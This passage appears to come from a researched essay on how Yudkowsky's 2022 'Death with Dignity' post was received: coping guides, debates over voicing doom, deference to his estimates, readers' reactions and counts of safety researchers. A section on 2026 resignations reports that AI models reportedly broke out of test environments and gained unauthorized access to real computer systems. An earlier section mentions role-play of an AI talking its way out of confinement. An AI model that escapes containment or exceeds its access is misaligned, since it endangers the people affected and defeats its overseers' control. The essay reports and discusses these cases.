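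Speyer doubted that the odds were so low, given how much is unknown, and thought the difficulty might be emotional. People may feel a small chance as zero, much as a computer rounds a number to zero when it is too small to store. The speech then quotes Yudkowsky's definition of dignity as a possible remedy. Speyer had thought about it for a while without deciding how far to endorse it, and offered it to the audience as "an option".

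### A man who was actually dying

Another Solstice speech, *Dying Outside, Part 2* by Finney, More and Alexander, compares the slogan with the death of Hal Finney, a programmer with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. By 2013 he was breathing and eating through tubes. He could still write software by moving his eyes, about fifty times more slowly than before, and he called his life very satisfying. When he died in August 2014, the company Alcor froze his body in the hope that somebody could one day revive him. Prediction markets put the chance of revival at 6 per cent.

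The narrator of the speech, presumably the blogger Scott Alexander, hated the "death with dignity" framing and officially sided with researchers who thought humanity's chances were pretty good. But he admitted that the phrase "sure does have a way of clearing the mind". He described Finney as someone who fought hard and hoped for a miracle without depending on one, very different from the resigned patient Ladish had imagined.

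In a podcast summary by Luisa Rodriguez, Spencer Greenberg makes a similar distinction between acceptance and resignation. His example is a patient who accepts that they will probably die and does everything possible to improve their odds. Finney and Greenberg's patient both fit Yudkowsky's meaning well, but Ladish's search results suggest that many people will first think of a patient who is resigned to dying.

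The speech about Finney ends with advice adapted from C. S. Lewis, who wrote that if an atomic bomb was going to destroy everyone, it should find them working, reading, bathing the children or playing darts. According to Scammell and DivineMango, Clara Collier read from the same essay at the Bay Area Solstice in December 2022. It is good advice for people who can't do anything about the bomb, but an alignment researcher would also need to know how much time to spend on reducing the danger from AI and how much on ordinary life.

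### Ruby's second guide

Three years after the first guide, Ruby (2025) returned to that question in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, calling the earlier advice fine but not a full answer to the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting everyone to die within a decade or two. A companion post, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, gathers other people's answers, with comments on each. By then Ruby thought the chance of a good outcome might be 3 or 5 per cent, but wasn't sure.

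The second guide recommends making room for painful feelings instead of fighting them, though this does not mean accepting the situation that causes them. Ruby wanted people to enjoy some of life's value now and work for the rest. Like Yudkowsky in Q1, Ruby thought people should work hardest in the middle of the success curve and play more at the bottom. Ruby also rejected any comfort that depended on believing something false or refusing to think about the danger.

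In a footnote, Ruby gave a tentative reason to prefer dignity to outs. Ruby remembered Yudkowsky saying that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70 per cent chance of success. Someone who says the chance of survival is 3 per cent but still works hard for it may secretly feel that the chance is much higher. A plan to earn one point of dignity could really have a 70 per cent chance, so people who pursue dignity have less need to fool themselves. The argument has the same difficulty as Turner's objection, because nobody can check whether they have earned the point.

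One commenter thought Ruby's determination to keep looking at the danger resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder. The commenter suggested an exercise based on a standard treatment: Ruby would spend one to five minutes privately making the best case that the risk was close to zero. The commenter said it would do no harm if Ruby briefly believed it.

Forum members were still linking to Ladish's post in 2026, including in an August FAQ on whether AGI would arrive too soon for reprogenetics to help. Reprogenetics uses genetic technology to influence the traits of future children, who might grow up to be better at solving problems like alignment. Ladish might call this an out, but it depends on a long wait for AGI while the children grow up, which is one of the comfortable assumptions Yudkowsky had warned about.

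## Should such pessimism be stated openly?

Yudkowsky thought people who believe the odds of survival are long should say so openly, and he gave most of his reasons in Q4 and Q5 of the post.

The questioner in Q4 gives two practical reasons for hiding the forecast: a calm public won't get in the way if an unexpected hope appears, and supporters who think there is plenty of hope will give more resources. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lie, their words stop carrying information, and they can no longer coordinate with others or with each other.

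Suppose a researcher announces a breakthrough 95 per cent of the time when there is one and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. Hearing the announcement multiplies the odds of a real breakthrough by 19. If the researcher wants to keep donors cheerful, and so announces a breakthrough 90 per cent of the time when there isn't one, the announcement multiplies the odds by less than 1.06, which is too little to justify changing anyone's plans.

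Yudkowsky also argued that people can't undo a deception quickly. He thought survival would depend on an unexpected development that many people would have to act on together. Someone who had spent years telling everyone that things were fine would then have to explain that they weren't, and that there was now something to do about it. Listeners would have little reason to believe this from a person who had just admitted to lying.

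Both arguments hold whatever the odds are, but only against lying, and an expert who never mentions a number hasn't deceived anyone. Yudkowsky addressed silence in Q5, writing that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people and that this "hasn't particularly worked", like everything else he had tried. In his view, there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He also thought that in the likeliest worlds where humanity survives, people had talked about the danger, even though this might have frightened others into doing unhelpful things.

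This case is weaker, because the failure of discretion doesn't show that frankness would have done better, and people who think humanity has a good chance of surviving still have plans that a panic could ruin. It also isn't clear how discreet Yudkowsky had been, since MIRI had published his "incredibly grim" assessment five months earlier.

### Upvoting a forecast you don't share

One reader wrote that seeing the post get so many upvotes "makes me feel like I'm going crazy", and asked people to explain their votes. Bensinger answered that he had upvoted it mainly because it encouraged people to talk candidly about how they think the world works. He also expected it to help a minority of those working on such risks, though not a tiny one, by warning them against saying false things for strategic reasons and against making hopeful assumptions because the alternative was doom. He had often seen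 the second habit among effective altruists.

A reader can welcome all of this without accepting the forecast. Bensinger himself described Yudkowsky as "still some guy who can be wrong about things", and said that most people working full-time on alignment thought doom much less likely than Yudkowsky did. Another commenter expected the post to discourage some readers and psychologically harm others, but still thought Yudkowsky was right to write it, because the value of honest statements of belief and a range of opinions outweighed these harms.

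Bensinger also objected to what he took to be a double standard. A reader had complained about the "confusion and concern" caused by MIRI's recent statements, and Bensinger worried that people would start demanding more from those who think doom likely than from those who think it unlikely. He argued that both groups are making factual claims and deserve the same scepticism, and that a stricter rule for alarming views would lead people to censor themselves.

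The reader replied that they had not meant to propose a stricter rule. They objected that Yudkowsky had given a very extreme probability without explaining his reasoning or what had changed his mind. Bensinger thought the published chat logs were an attempt to explain these things, and that it was better for MIRI to share too much than too little.

Even under equal scrutiny, extreme claims need more evidence than moderate ones. A person who starts from an even chance needs about ten bits of evidence to become 99.9 per cent sure of either doom or safety, but only 4.2 bits to put the risk at 5 per cent. People can start from other odds, though, and Bensinger's rule doesn't determine which are right. Someone who starts from the thought that new technologies have never yet killed everybody will want much more evidence from the pessimist, while someone who starts from the tendency of more capable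 species to displace less capable ones will want more from the optimist.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Critch's warning about self-fulfilling pessimism applies even to honest forecasts. For example, two AI companies might each be willing to pause if they think the other is at least 50 per cent likely to pause too. If both put the chance at 60 per cent, both pause. If a respected forecaster instead persuades them that the chance is only 40 per cent, neither pauses, and the forecaster seems to have been right.

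Yudkowsky's answer, in the preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, did more than limit his pessimism to the period after the technology had spread. He told anyone who would rather not destroy the world to consider joining Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, or whoever else was in front and felt the same way, and not to be too picky. Even if other developers ended the world a year later, he thought that was better than its ending immediately. "Maybe the horse will sing," he added, referring to an old story in which a condemned man wins a year's delay by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, since a lot can happen in a year.

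The April post has no passage like this. A manager at DeepMind or Anthropic who read its prediction about Facebook could easily conclude that stopping was pointless.

Yudkowsky's forecast rested mainly on the technical problem, and predicting that an alignment method will fail doesn't make it fail. But he also predicted that humanity wouldn't "even try very hard", and a prediction about effort is much more likely to affect the outcome. Finding out whether this prediction reduced anyone's effort would take readers' reports and experiments.

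### Putting outsiders off

A commenter with some experience of public relations said that people outside the forum value radical honesty less, and that Yudkowsky was "terrible at PR". The commenter's brother ignored the risks of AGI because Yudkowsky struck him as an alarmist with a cult-like following. The commenter thought the people Yudkowsky put off mattered a great deal, because even a small hostile group could do enormous damage.

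The brother's main examples, however, were both about secrecy. One was Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it. Yudkowsky had banned discussion of it on LessWrong. The other was a series of role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. He refused to release the transcripts. If anything, these examples favour openness. The commenter thought the ban had spread the basilisk much further than leaving it alone would have done.

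Another commenter replied that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would take the problem seriously. Both commenters could be right, because a writer can attract many supporters and also put off a few people whose help is badly needed. A third described him as extremely good at capturing attention but terrible at getting people to do what he wanted.

One question was whether the community should have hired communications professionals. Vaniver, who had worked in communications, agreed that the problem mattered but gave two reasons for accepting some bad publicity. First, some of what might be needed to save the world involves telling people to stop doing something they like, which will make enemies whatever the tone. Second, nobody yet knew which plan would work, so people had to keep thinking together. Vaniver pointed out that effective altruists compare charities to find the best ones, and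 that overselling any one of them would spoil the comparison.

One reader who favoured better publicity insisted that it didn't require lying, because people can be honest without being frank. An opponent answered that it still meant putting a filter between what people think and what they say. It does, but everyone who writes for the public filters to some extent, and Yudkowsky did so himself when he advised people to have their breakdowns in private. Q4 doesn't specify how strong the filter should be.

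Open pessimism can also make a forecaster look foolish too early. A later commenter expected a period after the first AGI arrives when everyone is still alive and alignment researchers can still do useful work. AI developers might then treat Yudkowsky and MIRI as a laughing stock, and it would not help Yudkowsky to point out that he had never said the first AGI would kill everyone. Any forecaster runs this risk if readers remember the prediction but forget its conditions. Spelling out the conditions reduces the risk, but the April post barely does so.

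By then, a reader open to persuasion would also have had to work out whether the author was joking. The argument over Q6 was about whether his answer was a lie, but even a reader who forgives the answer may doubt that a half-joking post is plain speaking. Bensinger's clarification cleared this up for people who read the comments, though nobody can be sure how many did.

### "AGI Ruin" and the missing reasons

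In June 2022, Yudkowsky published MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list that some readers had already seen in draft. *AGI Ruin* answered the complaint that he had given a verdict without an argument. In the preamble, he admits that he had failed several times to write a well-organized account. He says that people have different ideas about why humanity would survive, that each wants to hear about a different point first, and that some get loudly upset if they don't. He therefore settled for a "poorly organized list of individual rants", which he thought was "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing.

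The preamble also explains his prediction, which the April post had left vague. He would accept an AGI that could stop other people's dangerous AI if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He didn't require a proof of safety or an AI with perfect values. He also thought alignment was possible, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he doubted that anyone would find those ideas in time and get them right on the first attempt that mattered.

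This gave critics specific claims to dispute. Christiano soon published a list of where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky, and researchers on different sides of the later argument about deference recommended the list. Nobody could have written such a detailed reply to the statement alone that humanity's chance of survival was 0 per cent.

The list was a poor introduction for newcomers, however, because Yudkowsky assumed that readers already knew the basic arguments and sent everyone else elsewhere. The commenter who worried about a laughing stock wanted one complete model that led clearly to doom, but found brief assertions with little support and gave up before the end. A long list also does not show how much each item adds to the case. Twenty reasons that all depend on the same assumption are much weaker than twenty independent ones, so readers could find most of the items plausible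 and still not know whether to put the chance of doom at 30 per cent or 99.

### How much weight does one person's number deserve?

Readers who can't judge the arguments have to decide whom to trust. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought too many of them were trusting Yudkowsky. He noticed that the April post had caused a big reaction although it contained no substantial new arguments, and he couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than they would give the estimate of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time.

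Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He did not want pessimists to hide their views, because he thought dishonesty would be "corrosive". But he worried that an exaggerated estimate would draw people away from other dangers, make them anxious, and give the field a reputation for being irrational or even threatening.

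Garfinkel's evidence was a set of Yudkowsky's old forecasts. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using deep insights and little computing power to write an AI that improved itself and rapidly transformed the world. Garfinkel pointed out that progress since then had depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

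The first two forecasts were clearly wrong. The nanotechnology example is especially relevant because, like the 2022 forecast, it was a confident prediction that a new technology would soon kill everyone. But Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. A selection like this can show that someone sometimes makes large, confident mistakes, but not how often.

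People can also only record a prediction of extinction as a failure, because nobody would be left to record a success. This doesn't excuse the dates Yudkowsky gave for nanotechnology and AGI, which people could check like any other forecast.

Richard Ngo downvoted Garfinkel's post. He agreed that many people relied too heavily on Yudkowsky's views, but thought a mixed record was "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He thought cautious people look more reliable partly because they never make a large claim. Ngo wanted people to discount Yudkowsky's confidence but still give his general way of thinking more weight than almost anyone else's. He saw deference as mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and thought effective altruists had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's ideas over the previous decade.

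Garfinkel replied that being an innovative thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities. He argued that the community already took AI risk seriously, so it needed to know whether the risk was 5 per cent or 99. After the discussion, he conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer. He still held that being first to an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of it. For example, the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the most reliable guide to whether it is true.

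Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, used pandemic prevention to show how much the estimated probability of doom can matter. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be about 99.99 per cent. If that is right, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. If the risk from AI is below 50 per cent, as Shah thought, the same work keeps more than half its value. Ngo replied that nobody in the argument was proposing to adopt Yudkowsky's literal figure.

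Some arithmetic supports Ngo here. Suppose a funder gives 30 per cent weight to Yudkowsky's estimate of 99.99 per cent and the rest to a 4 per cent estimate like Garfinkel's. The average risk is about 33 per cent, so work on pandemics loses about a third of its value rather than nearly all of it. Only someone who defers to Yudkowsky almost completely would need to abandon it. But the funder's estimate of AI risk has still risen eightfold, which could easily change how much to spend on alignment. Shah's other examples also showed that people take more from an expert than estimates of risk. He might give a reading list he chose for new researchers a better than 50 per cent chance of helping someone become effective, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would give it less than 1 per cent.

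Ngo also distinguished between a researcher's personal estimate, based on their own reasoning, and one that already allows for what other experts think. If everyone reports the second kind, people end up deferring to people who are deferring to someone else, and the original thinking gets lost. A group learns more when its members say what they would have thought on their own, even if some answers are extreme and listeners have to do the averaging themselves. Yudkowsky's forecast was probably a personal estimate, since Bensinger thought it came mainly from his own models rather than from talking to others. Publishing it was therefore useful, but it would be unwise for readers to adopt it without weighing other experts' views.

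### When company staff say it

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI described candid communication as "a good default". By 2026, people at the leading AI companies were publicly making similar statements. In September of that year, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had helped to train new models, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* quotes his claim that "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". He thought this could happen by the end of the decade.

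Fortune (2026) reported that two people still at Anthropic had publicly confirmed some of what he said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. Ali (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan to solve the problem.

Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent risk, or odds of survival of 9 to 1, is far milder than Yudkowsky's. If we take Yudkowsky's rounded zero to mean a 0.1 per cent chance of survival, the two forecasts are about 13 bits apart in log-odds. Yet Hubinger's appeared in a story that reached a much larger audience, so a warning can get attention without claiming that disaster is nearly certain.

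Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. That accusation would have been hard to make against MIRI, a small nonprofit predicting its own failure. Coxon replied, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Axios thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Such people know more about what the next system can do, but that alone doesn't tell them whether anyone will be able to control it.

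Frankness alone may not explain why Coxon's warning spread. In a second article, Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's post, which had more than 100 million views within days, with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Fortune called it nearly identical, but the line it quoted was a much less frightening complaint, that safety was losing out to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma's post is a better comparison. He left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post had about a million views in its first two days. Coxon left the same company seven months later with a similarly bleak message and reached roughly a hundred times as many people.

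Circumstances had changed between 2022 and 2026. PBS reported that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and thought the year's incidents and advances had dried it out. Hubinger's support probably helped too, because each employee who speaks makes it a little easier for the next. On this account, Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 before conditions favored a large response, and the size of the 2026 response is little evidence of whether he was right to do so.

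The aftermath counts against one fear, that open talk of extinction will simply get people dismissed as a cult. In *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Even sceptics engaged with the substance. The security experts Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight of the kind of incident already on record, rather than panic.

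People still invested despite the attention. On 19 November, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record. The day before, a statement led by the Center for AI Safety had criticized the company for taking such risks, and more than 1,000 people eventually signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Some investors may not have believed the warnings. Others may have believed them but bought shares anyway, reasoning like the managers in Yudkowsky's story that somebody else would build the technology if Anthropic didn't.

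## What readers reported

People who already worried about AI were the most likely to take a prediction of extinction seriously, and critics feared that the post would make them give up. Some readers described their own reactions in the comments, and others passed on what friends or colleagues had told them. A first-hand report is decent evidence of how one person felt that day, but a second-hand report is weaker because most of the people who passed these on already had an opinion of the post.

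### Three students at MIT

The clearest report of anyone giving up came from the MIT student who had decided that the only hope was for Yudkowsky to be wrong. The student and two friends were in their final year of computer science, were about to start master's degrees, and had all seriously considered working on AI. Until that day, the student had preferred AI to a career in distributed systems or cryptography with the aim of earning money to give away. The student said the post had "singlehandedly convinced two of us (myself included)" not to work on AI or help with alignment. The account of the friend's decision is second-hand, and the student didn't say what the third had decided.

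Besides pointing out that the student was assuming the problem away, Christiano wrote that many people in the field disagreed with Yudkowsky's basic outlook and thought him wildly overconfident. They included most, or at least a plurality, of those Christiano thought had meaningful AI experience. Christiano argued that to reach the student's conclusion, you would have to reject Yudkowsky's outlook and also think Yudkowsky represented the field so completely that rejecting his work meant rejecting everyone else's. He thought this made sense only for someone who had become interested in AI safety because they trusted Yudkowsky. Such a person, he thought, should stop deferring to Yudkowsky and work out how they wanted to help the world, which could reasonably be through something other than AI safety.

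Bensinger endorsed most of this but was uneasy about the ending. He thought it might suggest that the post contained an obvious mistake, so anyone who had trusted Yudkowsky's forecast should now reject it. In his view, "our odds were low and have got lower" could be true, and a reader can't rule it out just by looking at it. He could think of one reasonable way the post might lead someone to quit. Someone who didn't care much about the distant future might work on an easy problem but not a hard one, and might play video games instead.

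Another commenter told the student that "impossible" and "easy" were not the only options, and that the student's work could be extremely valuable if Yudkowsky had misjudged the odds. Bensinger objected that this still made the work sound worthwhile only if Yudkowsky was wrong, although Yudkowsky had repeatedly supported the work at Redwood Research. The commenter apologised for the wording but pointed out that many newcomers don't share the assumptions that make small gains in log odds worth a career. For someone who thinks they have about ten years left and doesn't give overwhelming weight to future generations, raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is not obviously a good use of the time if it means sacrificing much of their career and peace of mind.

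That probably explains much of the difference between the student's reaction and Bensinger's. Someone who has already planned their life around the far future can consider doubling tiny odds a good year's work, but a student choosing a first job hasn't made that commitment.

It is hard to say how much the field lost, because the two students gave up on AI altogether, and most jobs in AI make systems more capable rather than safer. Christiano had remarked in passing that AI looked like a better way to earn money for charity than the student's alternatives. A commenter replied that they would much rather not send people who want to help the world to work on the most dangerous technology humanity was developing, and that it might even be worth paying some of them to stay away. By that standard, the students' decision would be a small gain if they would otherwise have become engineers at an ordinary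 AI company, but it could be a serious loss if they would have become alignment researchers. They still had a whole degree in which to change their minds, and nobody seems to have asked them later what they did.

### Tears, a drink and a lost day

Other readers described distress without a change of plan. One wrote that the post had made them cry, and asked for guidance on living with the idea that humanity is doomed. In the same comment, they argued that better mental health guidance would help researchers get more done. They also guessed that the idea of doom was hurting something like 10 to 40 per cent of AI researchers pretty badly, but admitted to knowing little about how researchers felt, so the estimate is unreliable.

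Another reader found the post extremely depressing and wondered whether to expect the end of the world within a century or two, and whether to go "full hedonist mode" immediately. The reader then concluded that nobody can accurately predict anything more than three years ahead, including human extinction, and so seems to have come away doubting the forecast.

A third reader answered a reminder that people can face reality without making themselves miserable by saying that they couldn't switch the misery off and were going out drinking. Someone replied that misery plus reality was then the best option available, but drinking until the end of the world wasn't, and referred them to Q1 of the post.

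These readers wrote while they were still upset, and none of them said how they felt a month later. A later complaint about the word "dignity", on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerned an article by Soares, so the first shock of the April post can't explain it. The reader who complained respected MIRI and thought many others felt the same way about the word, but added that they might "just" be weird, in which case they were happy for MIRI to keep using it. The defender who apologised said that people had competing needs, since a phrase that motivates one group can badly demotivate another, and suggested that somebody write instructions for making a web browser replace "dignity" with a more innocuous or sillier word.

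The second-hand reports are vaguer. One commenter had heard from three people who lost "the better part of a day or more" trying to stop thinking about the post. That is a small harm if it ended there, but the commenter didn't say whether it had, or how many other people they had talked to. Nardo wrote that a lot of the community thought the post was bad, and that some thought even reading it was harmful. Nardo was defending the post, so had no obvious reason to exaggerate its unpopularity.

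In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish said he had talked the day before to a leading alignment researcher, someone whose loss of motivation could matter a great deal. The researcher told him their motivation had "taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Ladish was pretty sure the effect was real but unsure how big it was. He was also arguing at the time that Yudkowsky discourages people from making plans, so he had a reason to remember the conversation. The researcher blamed Yudkowsky's habit of criticism rather than one post, and he would presumably have kept criticising plans even if he had never written "Death with Dignity".

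### Relief and resolve

Some readers felt better, including one who was calmer after reading the post and thanked Yudkowsky for being frank. Another wondered whether it had demotivated anyone, since people can control whether they behave with dignity but not whether the world survives, and a goal within their control ought to be more motivating. That is a reasonable guess, but several people in the same comment section reported being demotivated.

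One reader sent the post to their father, an old man who didn't know why anybody was worried about AGI. He replied that no one gets out alive and that his child should pray. The reader said this somehow helped, apparently because of the father's reply rather than the post.

Others said the post had hardly affected them. One commenter, who was already pessimistic when they entered the field, said a little extra doom wouldn't make someone who was trying to win the future give up. Another said they would have worked even harder on a good idea for solving alignment if they'd had one, but they didn't, so they were just cultivating a garden.

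A few readers said the post had moved them to act. One wrote that it had "finally convinced" them to try to solve alignment, because they now saw that nobody knew what to do and that they couldn't rely on experts to save the world. This reader also credited a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. The report's strategy had seemed unworkable to them. Another reader described a very similar experience and had decided to "somewhat radically re-orient" their life, but didn't say how.

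Some readers also asked for work. One volunteer was an amateur-level programmer who knew about AI mostly from reading the forum. A commenter tested the volunteer by asking for five or six ways a conference on AI safety might do more harm than good. The volunteer thought of seven, including a charismatic speaker who draws money away from better projects and ends up speeding the arrival of dangerous AI, and a bus crash that kills several important researchers on their way to the conference. The commenter was impressed and suggested that the volunteer try building up the AI safety community locally.

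The reader who took up alignment and the student who dropped it had both trusted the experts. The reader had assumed somebody competent was dealing with the problem, so news that MIRI had failed was a reason to step in. The student assumed that if someone as expert as Yudkowsky couldn't see a solution, there was no point in looking. Readers could react in opposite ways depending on whether they took him to mean that nobody had solved alignment or that nobody could. The post supports the first reading much better, but its "0 per cent" could easily mislead readers into the second.

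### People who arrived later

The largest claim about the post's influence came from a commenter who had talked to newcomers over the following year, and who "would not be surprised" if most people who got into alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 had done so mainly because of it. Most of the newcomers the commenter talked to said something like "man, I did not realize how dire the situation looked", or that they had thought MIRI was handling the problem.

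The second remark fits the post well and matches the first-hand account from the reader who had relied on experts. The estimate is much less reliable, because someone who chats to newcomers on LessWrong will mostly meet people who read LessWrong. Suppose a quarter of newcomers arrive through the forum, and 80 per cent of those credit the post, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The true share would be 27.5 per cent, but a person who talks mainly to newcomers from the forum would think it was a large majority.

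The commenter also couldn't learn from talking to newcomers how many people had stayed away. If the post had brought 50 people into the field and kept another 50 out, the commenter might have met most of the first 50 but would have had no occasion to meet the others. Yudkowsky also published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the much more capable GPT-4 the following March. Any of these could have persuaded someone that the situation was dire, and a person looking back may not be able to say which one did.

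On the Effective Altruism Forum, a joking timeline of the year credited the post with giving the field "a kick in the ass". The timeline's writer thought the post had probably increased the share of people who took extinction seriously, but added "Hopefully" and admitted they hadn't run a survey.

The phrase spread. In *Dying Outside, Part 2*, the Solstice speech about Hal Finney's death, the narrator mentions it and then remarks on light bulbs going on over people's heads. The speechwriter presumably wrote that line before seeing the audience, but clearly expected people to recognise the phrase. This is evidence that the phrase was well known, but not that it helped or hurt anyone.

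*Three Reflections from 101 EA Global Conversations* gives a less dramatic view. A forum member called Akash published it in late April 2022, after about 101 one-to-one conversations at effective altruism conferences in Oxford, Boston and London. Most were with people interested in AI safety or in building up the community around it. The three reflections are that many capable people lack connections, that people consider too few options, and that they should write their ideas down. None is about despair. Akash mentions "Death with Dignity" only once, as a reminder that some outcomes are worse than extinction, and suggests that if nobody can produce an aligned AGI, perhaps people can at least produce one that doesn't torture anyone.

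Akash talked to so many people that spring that he or she might have noticed if the post had demoralised a large part of the field, but Akash was looking for career advice to pass on and didn't ask about morale. Some of the conversations probably came before the post. Many of the people Akash met, including some who had already put more than 100 hours into AI safety, knew little of what researchers in Berkeley were discussing, so they may never have read it. Akash thought they should hear more of the gloom, and recommended that anyone training for AI safety research meet some "doomy people" and learn why they felt that way.

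### Help for distressed readers

Scammell and DivineMango published *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, the guide that lists Yudkowsky's post under wellbeing, in the same month as the post. They wrote that many people had shared their emotional strategies because the post had "generated so much conversation". They hoped to help readers reach a wellbeing that would last even if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero. They also warned that these conversations can worsen many existing mental health conditions, and told anyone who feared they were in crisis to see a professional.

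The guide is good evidence that some readers wanted help, but it doesn't show how many. Scammell and DivineMango called the post "partially in jest" and did not treat it as something readers needed protection from. They thought most people could agree on its main lesson, which they took to be that you should try to be rational and, if you can't, follow moral rules that guard against irresponsible action.

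They tell readers to start with Ruby's quick guide and then choose for themselves, because advice that helps one person may harm another. Some of the entries flatly disagree. Anna Salamon argues that AI is an emergency in an important sense, but that most people won't help by working themselves to exhaustion now. Duncan Sabien suggests judging yourself by whether you did the best you could with what you had, which is close to the attitude Turner distrusted. Valentine goes furthest, arguing that people who panic about something that no action in the next few minutes can change are not seeing reality accurately. He advises them to leave the discussion and "get sober".

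Another entry, by a writer called Justis, compares a 2 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse with more familiar risks. An American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a car crash and a 14 per cent chance of dying of cancer, and people still make plans and have children. The comparison is sensible if you think the risk from AI is about that size, but it doesn't help readers who have just accepted Yudkowsky's forecast, who are the most likely to need the guide.

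Scammell and DivineMango updated the guide in April 2023 and said it seemed more important than ever because AI had become much more capable over the previous year. By then, some of the people looking for help were probably reacting to the technology itself.

A climate activist with Scientist Rebellion, a protest group whose members were deliberately going to jail, replied to the reader who had cried. The activist wrote that some members had become too depressed, even suicidal, to keep acting, and that this had become one of the main threats to the movement. The group responded by treating mental health as a practical problem, with task forces and training. Members worked out which activities drained them and which gave them energy, and planned to keep going for at least another ten years. The activist said that burnout had fallen, and that optimism was neither necessary nor even helpful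 for the kind of hope that makes people act. This is one person's account of a different cause, but it suggests that people who expect to lose can keep working if those around them take the strain seriously.

### The forum's vote on 2022

LessWrong members vote again on each year's posts after time has passed, which provides a useful check on first reactions. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, members published 5,330 posts that year, and 168 got the early votes and written review needed to reach the final round. "Death with Dignity" finished second, behind *AGI Ruin*, though it had ranked only about twenty-fifth by points from everyday voting.

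Voters could mark a post as good, important or extremely important, for one, four or nine points, or vote against it. Someone who thought the MIRI post had damaged morale throughout the field could honestly have called it extremely important, though such a voter might have been more likely to vote against it. The voters were people who still cared about the forum more than a year later, so anyone who had left in distress had no say. Only one person had written a formal review of the post, the minimum for reaching the final round.

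None of the replies by Ladish, Turner and Ruby is among the 161 posts that finished with a positive score, possibly because nobody reviewed them. Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky came third.

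## Counts, surveys and experiments on discouragement

No study seems to have measured whether "Death with Dignity" discouraged people working on AI safety. The best test would have been to show the post to some researchers chosen at random, keep it from the others, and compare how many in each group left the field within a year. The field was too small for this to work well. If 10 per cent of researchers normally leave in a year and the post raised that to 15 per cent, the experiment would have needed nearly 1,400 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Only about 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022, and even if all of them had taken part, the experiment could have reliably detected the effect only if the post had at least doubled the share who left.

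The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of counts of people in the field, a survey of how they feel, and experiments in which members of the public read or heard other alarming messages.

### Growth since 2022

The figure of 400 comes from Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), which estimated that about 300 people were doing technical research full time and another 100 were doing non-technical work, such as policy research. Three years later, his *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. The total had grown by roughly 40 per cent a year, so the post clearly didn't drive most people out of the field.

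The post could still have driven some people out of the field. McAleese published his first count in September 2022, five months after the post, so the baseline did not include anyone who read it in April and quit straight away.

His method also hides short-term changes in staffing. He listed every organisation he could find, noted when it started, and guessed its number of full-time staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research. To draw a growth curve, he assumed that each organisation had always had its current number of staff. The curve therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. If a group lost a third of its people in the spring of 2022 and replaced them later, the curve would not show the loss.

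The totals are rough too. One commenter found the same organisation in the list twice. Another noticed that McAleese keeps raising his estimates for past years, and suggested that he might be undercounting the present field by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese told a third that the count leaves out people who see themselves as language-model researchers and spend only part of their time on safety. If "Death with Dignity" kept 100 people out of the field for good, the 2025 total would have been 1,200 without it instead of 1,100, a difference too small to detect in figures this uncertain.

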